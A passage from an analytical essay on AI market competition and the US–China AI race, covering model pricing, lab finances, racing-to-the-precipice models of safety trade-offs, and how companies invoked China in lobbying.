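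The price of a given level of AI ability fell sharply. Demirer and colleagues grouped models by test score and tracked the price of the cheapest model in each group. At GPT-4's level, the price fell by a factor of 1,000 in two years, or about 97% a year. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* reports a slower fall of around 90% in GPT-4's first 16 months, or about 82% a year.

Customers did not pay less per token on average in 2025, because they kept moving to better models. In 2026 they did. Between early January and late November the average price of a million tokens on OpenRouter fell by 84%, from $0.88 to $0.14. 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) gives the main causes, in percentage points:

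| Cause of the fall in the average price | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Models reused text they had already processed | 33 |
| Customers moved to cheaper open-weight models | 28 |
| Input, which costs less than output, became a larger share of use | 16 |
| New models had lower launch prices | 3 |

The leading labs seem to have avoided the ruinous price-cutting that Korinek and Vipra thought was close in 2024, probably because customers did not regard the labs' models as interchangeable. Closed models, whose makers keep the parameters private, mostly stay at their launch price. When Demirer and colleagues weighted models by use, they found that about 1% of closed models' prices changed in a typical week of 2025, compared with 10.5% of open-weight models' prices.

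Competition is fiercer among companies that run open-weight models for others. Fifty of them offered the most popular DeepSeek model in late 2026, according to ifanr, yet the most expensive charged 17 times as much as the cheapest. Speed, reliability and promises not to store customers' data explain some of the difference. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when one provider of an open-weight model charges 10% less, use of its service rises by about 11%, which is a weak response for nominally the same product.

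Use of open-weight models grew sharply. According to *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), Chinese open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's weekly tokens rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, and averaged about 13% over the year. *State of AI 2026* (OpenRouter, 2026) shows that the share of all open-weight models rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026. Seven Chinese developers supplied 87% of open-weight tokens in the last eight weeks of that period, which implies that they supplied about two thirds of all tokens on OpenRouter.

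Closed models still accounted for nearly three quarters of spending, because Claude Opus 5.5 cost about $0.59 per million tokens and the most popular DeepSeek model about $0.02. The closed labs did not necessarily lose customers. OpenRouter's weekly total grew from 5.4 trillion tokens to 250 trillion, so closed models processed about 15 times as many tokens at the end as at the beginning, even though their share of tokens fell from 69% to 22%.

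Much of the new use came from AI agents, which reread the same instructions and files at every step. By November agents accounted for 79% of tokens but only 54% of spending. A few heavy users can therefore change the rankings substantially. In the week to 7 December 2026, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* show the leading DeepSeek model falling 28%, a new Tencent model falling 65% and Claude Opus 5.5 rising 46%. Spending is a better guide to which companies are winning, because it funds their next models.

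The best open-weight models were some months behind the best closed ones in late 2026. Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, passed 65% of tasks on the company's own coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% at ten times the cost, The Rundown AI reported in December. The gap matters for difficult work, but many customers don't need the best model. Of the ten models ranked highest in ability in November, only two, both versions of Claude, accounted for more than 1% of the tokens used on OpenRouter, according to ifanr.

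This division of the market limits how much a lab could gain under the winner-take-all explanation. Open-weight models limit what a leading lab can charge for ordinary tasks, and that limit falls every few months. The lab can still charge high prices for work that only its newest model does well, but to keep doing so it has to keep paying for new models. To win the market, a lab would need a lead that open-weight developers could not close within a few months.

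### Chatbots and coding tools

OpenAI still leads in chatbots. It said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users across all its products, while ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million in October 2025. Alphabet said in October 2026 that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. Monthly counts include people who open an app only once a month, so OpenAI's lead is larger than the difference between these figures. But Gemini grew at least as fast. Google can also offer its model to everyone who uses its search engine, an advantage that the AI Now Institute calls unbeatable. Consumer chatbots fit the winner-take-all explanation better than the labs' other products do, though they seem to have two big winners so far.

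In coding, Claude models led on OpenRouter for most of 2025, until xAI's cheap model overtook them in tokens. Anthropic took 76% of spending on coding there in January 2026 and 39% in November. Over the year, ifanr reports, three Chinese developers, Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek, raised their combined share from 4% to 34%. Anthropic was still the largest seller, but its lead had shrunk at a time when its models were among the best available. The data omit Cursor, a popular coding app, and programmers who pay Anthropic or OpenAI directly for coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex, so Anthropic's share of the whole coding market could be much higher or lower.

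### Could the large technology companies win whichever model leads?

The AI Now Institute argues that "the house always wins". On this view, the labs are like gamblers in a casino owned by Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Every chatbot answer uses computing that somebody has to pay for. The cloud companies profit from controlling the supply if computing stays scarce, and if models become more efficient, their costs fall and people use AI more. They also own the software through which most people will meet AI, and they can afford to lose money for years while they find out which products sell.

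Share prices in January 2025 gave some support to this argument. After DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest and much cheaper to train, Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17% in a day, but those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. Investors apparently thought that cheap models would hurt Nvidia, which sells chips, and help companies that sell products to the public.

The weaker part of the argument is that cloud companies gain from efficiency in every case. They would lose money on the many data centres they have already paid for if each task needed much less computing and demand did not grow enough to compensate. Demand did grow enough on OpenRouter, where spending rose 8.4-fold between January and November 2026 while the average price fell by 84%. But agents were also becoming much more capable, which would have increased demand even if prices had not fallen. Since early October,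 spending has grown more slowly than use.

If the AI Now Institute is right, most of the profit the labs are competing for may go to their suppliers. Nvidia's quarterly profit was nearly four times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. This supports the general idea that owners of scarce inputs gain most, though so far the biggest gains have gone to a chipmaker that also supplies the cloud companies.

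### What Meta's offers imply about the prize

Firms rarely publish what they think winning is worth, but it can be partly inferred from what they pay researchers. If the winner of the race stood to earn $1 trillion, the $250 million that Meta reportedly offered one researcher would pay for itself if it raised Meta's chance of winning by 0.025 percentage points. If the prize were $50 billion, it would have to raise that chance by 0.5 percentage points.

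The offers would also make sense in a market with many profitable firms. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, so a researcher who made that equipment 1% more productive would be worth $650 million to the company. The size of the offers therefore shows that Meta expected to operate on an enormous scale, but not whether it expected a single winner.

Meta's own revenue forecast is more direct evidence. In 2024 the company predicted that generative AI would bring in $2 to $3 billion in 2025 and as much as $1.4 trillion by 2035, according to a TechCrunch report cited by the AI Now Institute. $250 million would seem a small amount to someone who believed the higher figure.

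By late 2026 the hiring had not made Meta the leader. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Meta's new model, Muse Wonder, a score of 44, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, though the comparison left out the stronger version of Muse Wonder. Meta's Llama models had fallen from a third of open-weight use on OpenRouter to less than 0.1%.

### What Anthropic earned and promised to spend

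Anthropic published its accounts in November 2026, before it sold shares to the public. Its revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, about 12 times as much as a year earlier, Fortune reported. Growth from one quarter to the next slowed from about 144% to 47%, and the company had an operating loss of $567 million after a profit in the second quarter. It blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, which has little to do with how the business performed.

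Anthropic had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Earning that much revenue would take about 13 years at the third quarter's rate, or about five if revenue grew by half every year. Anthropic would still have to pay its staff and other costs. Such commitments are reasonable only if a company expects very fast growth to continue.

Long-term computing contracts also make it harder for labs to slow down. A lab that has committed to paying for computing capacity years in advance needs customers to use it, and may cut prices or release models sooner to attract them. The race can therefore continue even after lab leaders become less confident about what winning would bring.

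### A race for a prize, or a bubble?

The simplest alternative to the winner-take-all explanation is that investors copied one another. An investor with doubts about AI sees respected funds buying, assumes they have better information, and buys too. The next investor sees even more buyers and does not realise that some of them were only copying. Copying can push prices up a long way with little new information. Fund managers also follow the crowd because clients forgive a loss more easily if every other fund made the same mistake. The AI Now Institute thinks fear of missing out drove the market more than sound business decisions did.

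Deals between AI companies and their suppliers can add to a bubble by making demand for AI look stronger to outsiders than it is. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to spend billions on Microsoft's cloud, so part of the investment came back to Microsoft as revenue.

Imitation alone does not explain everything, since customers outside the industry supplied much of the growth in labs' revenue, and investors distinguished carefully between companies on the day Nvidia's shares fell in January 2025. But Anthropic's share price in its first weeks of trading suggests that nobody had a firm idea of the company's value. The shares rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, or about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. They fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December were about 45% above it, according to Fortune.

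A crash would not settle whether the high prices were rational. In a rational contest for one large prize, most competitors lose nearly everything they spend, and their investors may have known this when they paid. MIT FutureTech reports that bond investors do not seem to expect AI to transform the economy soon, but that alone would not make the high prices irrational, because a lab could earn very large profits even if the economy grew at its usual rate.

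Whether companies' values move together or in opposite directions would be better evidence. If only one lab can win, a breakthrough at Google should make Anthropic's shares fall, because it lowers Anthropic's chance of winning. If investors are buying anything connected with AI, the shares should rise and fall together. News that AI in general is improving could also lift every lab's value, so the best tests would be surprises about one lab's position, such as a lead in a particular market or the loss of an important team. By early December 2026, Anthropic had been listed for only about two weeks, too short for a good test.

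Another difference concerns labs that fall behind. Investors in a rational contest should stop funding a lab once its chance of winning no longer justifies the cost, while imitators will keep paying as long as others do. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of closed-model developers on OpenRouter stayed at ten from April to December 2025, while the number of open-weight developers rose to 75. Newcomers avoided the most expensive part of the market, as careful investors would. Among established companies, the evidence favors imitation, since Meta, Amazon and Mistral were all still releasing large new models in late 2026 despite being well behind. But Meta and Amazon can pay for this from their other businesses, and may want good models for their own products even if they never lead. Mistral and other independent labs have to persuade investors again at each funding round, so whether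 they can still raise money after falling further behind will be better evidence of why people invest.

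## The argument that the United States must reach advanced AI before China

An AI company that falls behind its rivals loses its investors' money. According to the China account, a country that falls behind could lose its independence, so it should accept costs and risks that no company would. The argument has four premises:

- Advanced AI will give its first holder a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological lead large enough to dominate all rivals.
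- China is close enough to get there first.
- A Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers of hurrying.
- If the United States held back, China would not.

If China is close enough to reach advanced AI before the United States, it is also close enough to reach it soon after the United States does. The evidence that makes China look dangerous therefore also makes it less likely that anyone will gain a decisive advantage.

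### From Bostrom to Amodei

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted by Dan Wang, defined a decisive strategic advantage as a technology sufficient for "complete world domination". The idea is not specific to the United States and China.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence would give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". His main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects billions of AI researchers to compress decades of military research into a few years, so that a country one to three years ahead in AI could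 win as easily.

Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, so Aschenbrenner has to argue that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. He suggests that better sensors might find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones might sabotage warheads, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each missile. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods. Disarming China seems to me the weakest step in the argument, because an attacker that missed a single submarine could still lose several cities.

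In 2024 Aschenbrenner ranked the best Chinese models with those of second-tier American labs, but he thought China could catch up by building more data centres and stealing American algorithms. He estimated that Huawei's AI chips cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, which China could afford. He expected electricity to be the main constraint, and in ten years China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States had in total.

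Dario Amodei made a more cautious version of the argument in January 2025, days after DeepSeek's new model alarmed American investors. His essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argued that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get the chips, both countries would have such AI; otherwise, only the United States and its allies would. Amodei raised the possibility that, in the second case, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI can help to build better AI.

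Amodei concluded that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting millions of chips. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion. He argued that smugglers can hide a trade of that size but not one of $100 billion. Aschenbrenner also supported the controls, but if he was right that China could manage with its own chips, the controls would achieve less than Amodei hoped, and protecting the labs' secrets would matter more.

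### Three meanings of "race"

Bostrom's definition implies a short race in which the winner can stop anyone else from finishing. A delay of a few months may lose the race, and policies that would take ten years to produce benefits hardly matter.

Other people use "race" to mean a long competition to put AI to use throughout an economy, as countries once did with electricity. Nobody wins such a competition on a particular day. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) points out that if AI spreads as gradually as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states can keep rough military parity with the country that leads in AI development. In that case, power stations, factories and sensible laws matter at least as much as the best model.

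Arms races arise from what political scientists call a security dilemma, in which the steps one country takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. A race can start from a mistake, even if neither country wants to dominate the other. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's story makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the situation with the nuclear rivalry of the late 1950s and early 1960s. He recommends a détente based on AI arms control, which he expects to restrain the competition between American companies as well.

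People often use evidence of one kind of race to argue that another is under way. If Chinese factories adopt AI quickly, for example, China may do well in a competition that lasts decades, but this does not show that its government is sprinting towards superintelligence. The mistake matters because speed is valuable in a sprint, much less valuable in a long competition, and harmful in an arms race if it frightens the other side into going faster.

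### A model of racing and safety

How much caution would competitors give up to win a sprint? Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, answered this with a simple model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how careful to be. The model has five quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ.
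- µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.
- s is the team's safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it does not care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s, whatever precautions the losers took, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

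Suppose two teams do not know how capable either of them is, and µ and e both equal 1. If both take full precautions, each has a 50% chance of being first with a safe AI. If one team lowers its safety level to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%, and its chance of being first with a safe AI rises to 53.6%. The other team has the same reason to lower its own safety level. They stop only when both reach 0.5, because the danger added by any further cut would outweigh the better chance of winning. At that point, each team has a 25% chance of being first with a safe AI, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

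In general, a team that lowers its safety level by a small amount gains 1/µ times that amount in its chance of winning, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. In return, it accepts extra danger in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The two balance when s = µ/(e × n), so when nobody knows anyone's capability:

chance of disaster = 1 − µ/(e × n), or zero if µ is at least e × n

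Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | µ | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

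Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, as does an increase in the importance of skill relative to risk-taking. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win when there are many teams.

The surprising result is that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has to take big risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind must cut corners on safety to stay ahead. Teams without this knowledge choose a moderate level of caution and keep to it. This is a problem for arms control, which usually depends on countries knowing what their rivals are doing.

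The model partly supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a large American lead would make AI safer. When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity (e), up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.5 leaves a 50% chance of disaster, and a lead of 1 removes the danger. Aschenbrenner wants a lead of about two years, so that the United States could stop for perhaps six months at a critical moment to make its AI safer. He writes that a lead of only two months would leave no margin for safety. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones, so the American lead was much closer to two months than to two years.

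In the model, chance determines the lead, but real countries have to race for it. A country that races to build a safe lead may give up the caution that the lead was meant to allow.

The formula can also estimate how much China adds to the danger. If µ and e are both 1 and nobody's capability is known, four American labs and one Chinese lab face an 80% chance of disaster. Without the Chinese lab, the chance falls only to 75%. It would fall to 50% if the American labs also became half as hostile to one another. Rivalry with China therefore matters most if it prevents American companies from trusting each other. Removing China would change little if those companies would still compete just as fiercely for customers.

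These percentages are illustrative, since nobody knows the real values of µ and e. The model also assumes the sprint's premise that only the first AI counts. It caps enmity at 1, although some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red". Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, that the same attitude could lead officials to accept a greater than 10% risk of losing control of AI.

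### Is there a finish line?

Dan Wang doubts that anyone will gain a decisive advantage from AI, because Chinese labs are so close behind. He compares AI to the atomic bomb, which the United States could not keep to itself. China's electricity generating capacity grew from a third of America's in 2000 to more than two and a half times as much in 2024. A large share of the researchers at American labs studied at Chinese universities, and some may go home. Wang recalls Qian Xuesen, a Caltech professor who built missiles for China after the United States deported him early in the Cold War.

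Wang would rather the United States tried to "win the AI future" than the AI race. That would mean building power stations, reviving manufacturing and working out how companies can use the technology. He thinks Chinese firms have a head start here because they are more interested in putting AI into robots and production lines than in building superintelligence. He also complains that people who believe in a sprint lose interest in any problem more than a few years away.

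In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen argues that the history of the atomic bomb supports both sides of the debate over whether being first matters. The Second World War would have ended differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. It is less clear that coming second, third or fourth made much difference in the Cold War. The value of being first therefore depends on whether the United States and China are in a struggle for survival or a long contest for advantage. I would add that an advantage is decisive only if the country that holds it is willing to use it. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not use the bomb to stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

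Aschenbrenner would reply to Wang that the next lead will be different. If AI begins to improve itself very quickly, a few months could separate AI about as capable as people from AI far more capable, and the leader might disable its rivals' computers before they caught up. Wang allows for this when he writes that China will follow unless the advantage is decisive immediately. They therefore disagree mostly about how fast AI would improve near the end of the race. In Gan's model of AI-accelerated research, a rival that started a month late finished only about 11 days behind. If real leads shrink like that, the leader would have to take drastic action within days, probably with weapons it had never tested.

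### Would racing provoke sabotage or war?

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind the sprint and argue that they make it self-defeating. If superintelligence would let the United States disarm China, Chinese leaders who understood this would see the American project as a threat to their country's survival. They might attack it before it was finished, with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear ones, if they judged that a limited attack on data centres was less dangerous than letting the project succeed.

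According to Katzke and Futerman, the United States could avoid this danger in only three ways. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and there would be no need to beat it. The project might stay secret, but its enormous data centres and heavy electricity use would be hard to hide. Or China might expect to win and so not attack, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no time to spare for safety. The American lead also disappears if China can steal the results, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

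*Superintelligence Strategy* also expects rivals to interfere. It proposes that countries deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close, as nuclear powers deter attacks by threatening to retaliate. One of its three authors is Alexandr Wang, who bought the "AI War" advertisement. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival's project. The threat also works only if countries can tell when a rival is getting close, and AI capabilities are much harder to measure than missile stockpiles.

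Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that anyone would start a war. Most leaders are likely to regard superintelligence as science fiction until they see it, and neither country seems likely to attack a nuclear power to stop an activity that looks harmless. Leaders would be more willing to take that risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. The danger of war would therefore be greatest near the end of a sprint, when the leading country had most to gain by continuing.

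Aschenbrenner acknowledges this danger, writing that the incentives to strike first will be "tremendous". He proposes offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. China would accept limits on AI weapons, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits of AI and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. But China would have little reason to trust a promise from a country that was about to become powerful enough to break it. The offer would be more believable while China could still retaliate, but at that point the United States would not yet have the commanding lead that was supposed to make China accept.

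### Could both countries hold back?

Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which racing is rational. In it, American officials believe that if they build superintelligence, there is a 10% chance that they will lose control of it and endanger human survival. They also believe that if they don't build it, there is a 20% chance that China will. They consider that outcome as bad as losing control themselves, whether or not China keeps control, so they build it.

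The answer depends on treating Chinese dominance as no better than human extinction. If officials instead think dominance is half as bad as extinction, and China would run the same 10% risk of losing control, then holding back is as bad as an 11% chance of extinction, compared with 10% for building. But if the American project also had even a 2% chance of causing a war nearly as bad as extinction, holding back would be better. This comparison is the least examined part of the China account, because its supporters usually describe Chinese dominance in detail but rarely estimate how much danger they would accept to prevent it.

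Officials would also hold back if they could make a Chinese project less likely. Whether an agreement could do that depends on what each country wants most. In a prisoner's dilemma, like the rush to save in Maresca's model, every promise is worthless. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is so dangerous even to the winner that both countries would prefer that nobody built it. They call this a trust dilemma, and illustrate it with these payoffs for one country:

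| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to be more than one in two. If racing alone were worth 12, the country should race whatever it believed about its rival. The choice therefore depends largely on whether leaders see having their own superintelligence as a prize or a danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

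Aschenbrenner considers such a treaty fanciful. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could safely reduce their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building a few hundred more would have gained little. In AI, a country that cheated would gain a decisive advantage if a lead of a few months is enough. Katzke and Futerman answer that the largest data centres are easy to see from outside, and that inspections need not be perfect when both sides have so much to lose.

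I find that answer only partly convincing. Katzke and Futerman assume that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, but private companies develop the most advanced models to sell them, and use the same data centres to do it. Rendall and colleagues also point out that better algorithms may eventually make smaller data centres sufficient for such a project. An agreement would probably have to restrict commercial AI too, which would cost both countries much more than the payoffs in the table suggest.

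### Why Amodei still wants a democratic lead

Amodei takes the dangers of AI seriously and still wants democracies to stay ahead. He fears that if the United States and China had equally good AI, China could put more of its talent and money into military uses and, with its large industrial base, take a commanding lead in everything. He also expects an authoritarian government with a record of human rights violations to act with far less restraint if it can match the United States. He says he wants to prevent China from gaining military dominance, not to deny it the medical and economic benefits of AI.

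In February 2025 Amodei told Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk that wanting export controls and worrying about a race did not really conflict. He most feared a race between two evenly matched countries, since neither could then risk slowing down. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this point, at least when both sides know how their capabilities compare.

One objection to chip controls is that they cannot secure a lead if China can steal the finished model. In a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, one participant claimed that China and several other countries could do so almost immediately. Another replied that they would probably still lack the chips to run enough copies to compete. That reply is good if AI's power comes from millions of copies working at once, but weaker if a few copies would be enough to help design the next model.

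Katzke and Futerman object that an American victory might not preserve democracy either. AI that could overpower foreign armies would also give the few people who controlled it an overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, and a hurried, secret project would leave little time to design safeguards. Amodei recognises part of this problem in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which compares powerful AI to a country of 50 million geniuses who think ten times as fast as everyone else. He worries that a dictator or a "rogue corporate actor" could use it to dominate the world. An American lead would protect only against the dictator.

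Amodei's argument also gives companies less reason to hurry than Aschenbrenner's does. Export controls create a lead by slowing China down, so American labs do not have to work faster. A lab that wanted the lead for the sake of safety would support the controls and use some of the extra time for precautions. If it still released models as quickly as it could, competition with other American labs would explain its speed better than fear of China would.

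## Did rivalry with China drive the companies, or did they use it?

American companies had reasons to talk about China whether or not they feared it. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word "China" to a proposal gets it done. The simplest alternative to the China explanation is that companies cited the rivalry to win contracts, subsidies and lighter regulation they wanted anyway. If fear of China drove them, their plans should have changed when the news from China changed, and they should sometimes have supported policies that cost them money.

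### Early lobbying and the 2022 chip controls

American worries about losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman sought billions of dollars of government money for OpenAI, warning American intelligence officials that China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official concluded that this was just a sales pitch, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, appeared before the Senate in 2018 after a scandal over the misuse of users' data, and warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave the United States behind Chinese competitors. The defence contractor Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they pressed for a larger military AI budget, and both won large defence contracts.

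The chip controls of October 2022 are harder to explain as a favour to industry, because American chipmakers lost sales. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) recounts that the Biden administration began to require licences for sales of certain advanced chips to China. Transformer traces the controls, introduced a month before ChatGPT appeared, to a few officials, including Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford.

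Axios reported in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior team also came back to China. Those conversations were not fully private, but officials who used China only as a slogan would have had less reason to bring it up in them. Some of the people behind the policy did have links to AI companies. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded two of the most influential think tanks, had given OpenAI $30 million and has close ties to Anthropic. (It is also Transformer's main funder.) These links may have affected which dangers officials took seriously, but they do not explain a policy that Nvidia opposed and called "misguided". Rivalry with China explains the 2022 controls well.

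Rivalry with China explains the companies' campaign against regulation less well. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses frequently appealed to hostility between countries. One witness, Rijul Gupta of the start-up DeepMedia AI, warned senators against adopting China's regulations. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the technology industry's main trade group warned at a 2023 hearing that excessive regulation would give "authoritarian nations" an advantage. Industry thus used China's strict rules as an argument against regulation, while also claiming that American rules would help China.

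In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". But China's AI industry is one of the most heavily regulated in the world, according to *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* by Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China.

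### What changed after DeepSeek's release

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, later said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke it. But Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke the order, so R1 cannot have been the reason.

The largest spending plan of the period also came too early to be a response. Trump hosted Altman at the White House on 21 January to announce Stargate, a project to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure (The Washington Times, 2025). A plan of that size takes more than a day to put together. Alexandr Wang's "AI War" advertisement appeared the same day and repeated arguments he had made for years.

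OpenAI was already making its case about China before R1. On 13 January it published *AI in America*, a set of policy proposals that called AI "a race America can and must win" and warned that $175 billion waiting in global funds would go to Chinese-backed projects if the United States did not attract it. Axios' *OpenAI's new "blueprint"* (2025) explains that the company wanted to show the incoming administration what jobs and investment it could offer, partly because Elon Musk, a declared enemy of OpenAI, had influence with the new president. In March OpenAI made the same argument to the White House, but it now put the waiting money at "hundreds of billions" and cited DeepSeek as evidence of the threat.

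Spending rose after R1. Five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the International Energy Agency expected another 75% increase in 2026, according to ABC News. But Korinek and Vipra found that spending on computing for frontier models had already been growing about threefold a year for 15 years. Continued growth is therefore not evidence that companies were reacting to China. R1 was so cheap to train that it could even have given them a reason to spend less, as investors seemed to fear when they sold Nvidia's shares.

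### What companies asked the White House for

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its planned AI Action Plan should contain. It received more than 10,000 comments, according to the White House (2025). Transformer reports that OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal. This is mostly accurate. The word "China" appears only a few times, but counting the abbreviations for the People's Republic and its Communist Party brings the total above 30. All five groups of proposals refer to the rivalry, though many individual measures, such as faster security approval for government software, do not.

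OpenAI (2025) proposed that AI companies voluntarily share information with the federal government in return for relief from state laws, including those on the safety of frontier models. It argued that states can enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. It also asked for tax credits, loans and government purchase guarantees for data centres, and for exemptions on national security grounds from environmental review.

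OpenAI invoked China most boldly on copyright, writing that if Chinese developers can train on any data while American companies lack fair use rights, "the race for AI is effectively over". Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* calls it absurd to suggest that the United States would immediately lose if its companies had to pay for licences. OpenAI did not estimate how much licences would cost or how much that would slow American labs, and its argument needs both estimates.

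Other companies drew different conclusions from the same rivalry. The table combines requests from these submissions with others that Transformer describes:

| Who | What they asked for, citing China | Their main interest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Relief from state laws, free use of copyrighted text, help with data centres | Develops and sells closed models |
| Meta | No export controls on open models | Gives away its Llama models |
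| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls, government testing of new models | Sells closed models |
| Nvidia | Freedom to sell chips abroad | Sells chips |
| Palantir and Scale AI | A larger military AI budget | Sell to the military |

Nearly every company argued that beating China required the policy that suited its business. Anthropic's request for testing is a partial exception. It cited the fact that R1 answered most questions about biological weapons, but it wanted the government to be able to test American models too, including its own. Anthropic has long paid more attention to safety than its rivals, and Platformer reads the request as a way to interest the Trump administration in those risks by presenting them as national security issues. If so, Anthropic also used the rivalry with China to seek something it already wanted, though in its case that meant more scrutiny of its own models.

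Trump published the Action Plan in July 2025. Its first line says that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan called for fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction of AI infrastructure, more government use of AI, and wide adoption of American technology abroad. It also discouraged states from regulating AI. The plan matches four of OpenAI's five groups of proposals, but this is weak evidence that lobbying worked, because the administration had made clear that it disliked regulation before it asked for comments.

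OpenAI then concentrated on electricity. Its *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), published in September, pointed out that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, a third of all existing American capacity. The comparison is reasonable, but a company planning enormous data centres would want more power stations even without competition from China.

### Selling chips to the rival

The Trump administration still described AI as a race but changed what winning meant. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Sacks said the United States would win if the world ran on American technology rather than China's, and that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own chips. Nvidia made a similar argument for selling more chips to China, while Anthropic argued for selling fewer. Both companies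 said their policy would help the United States win.

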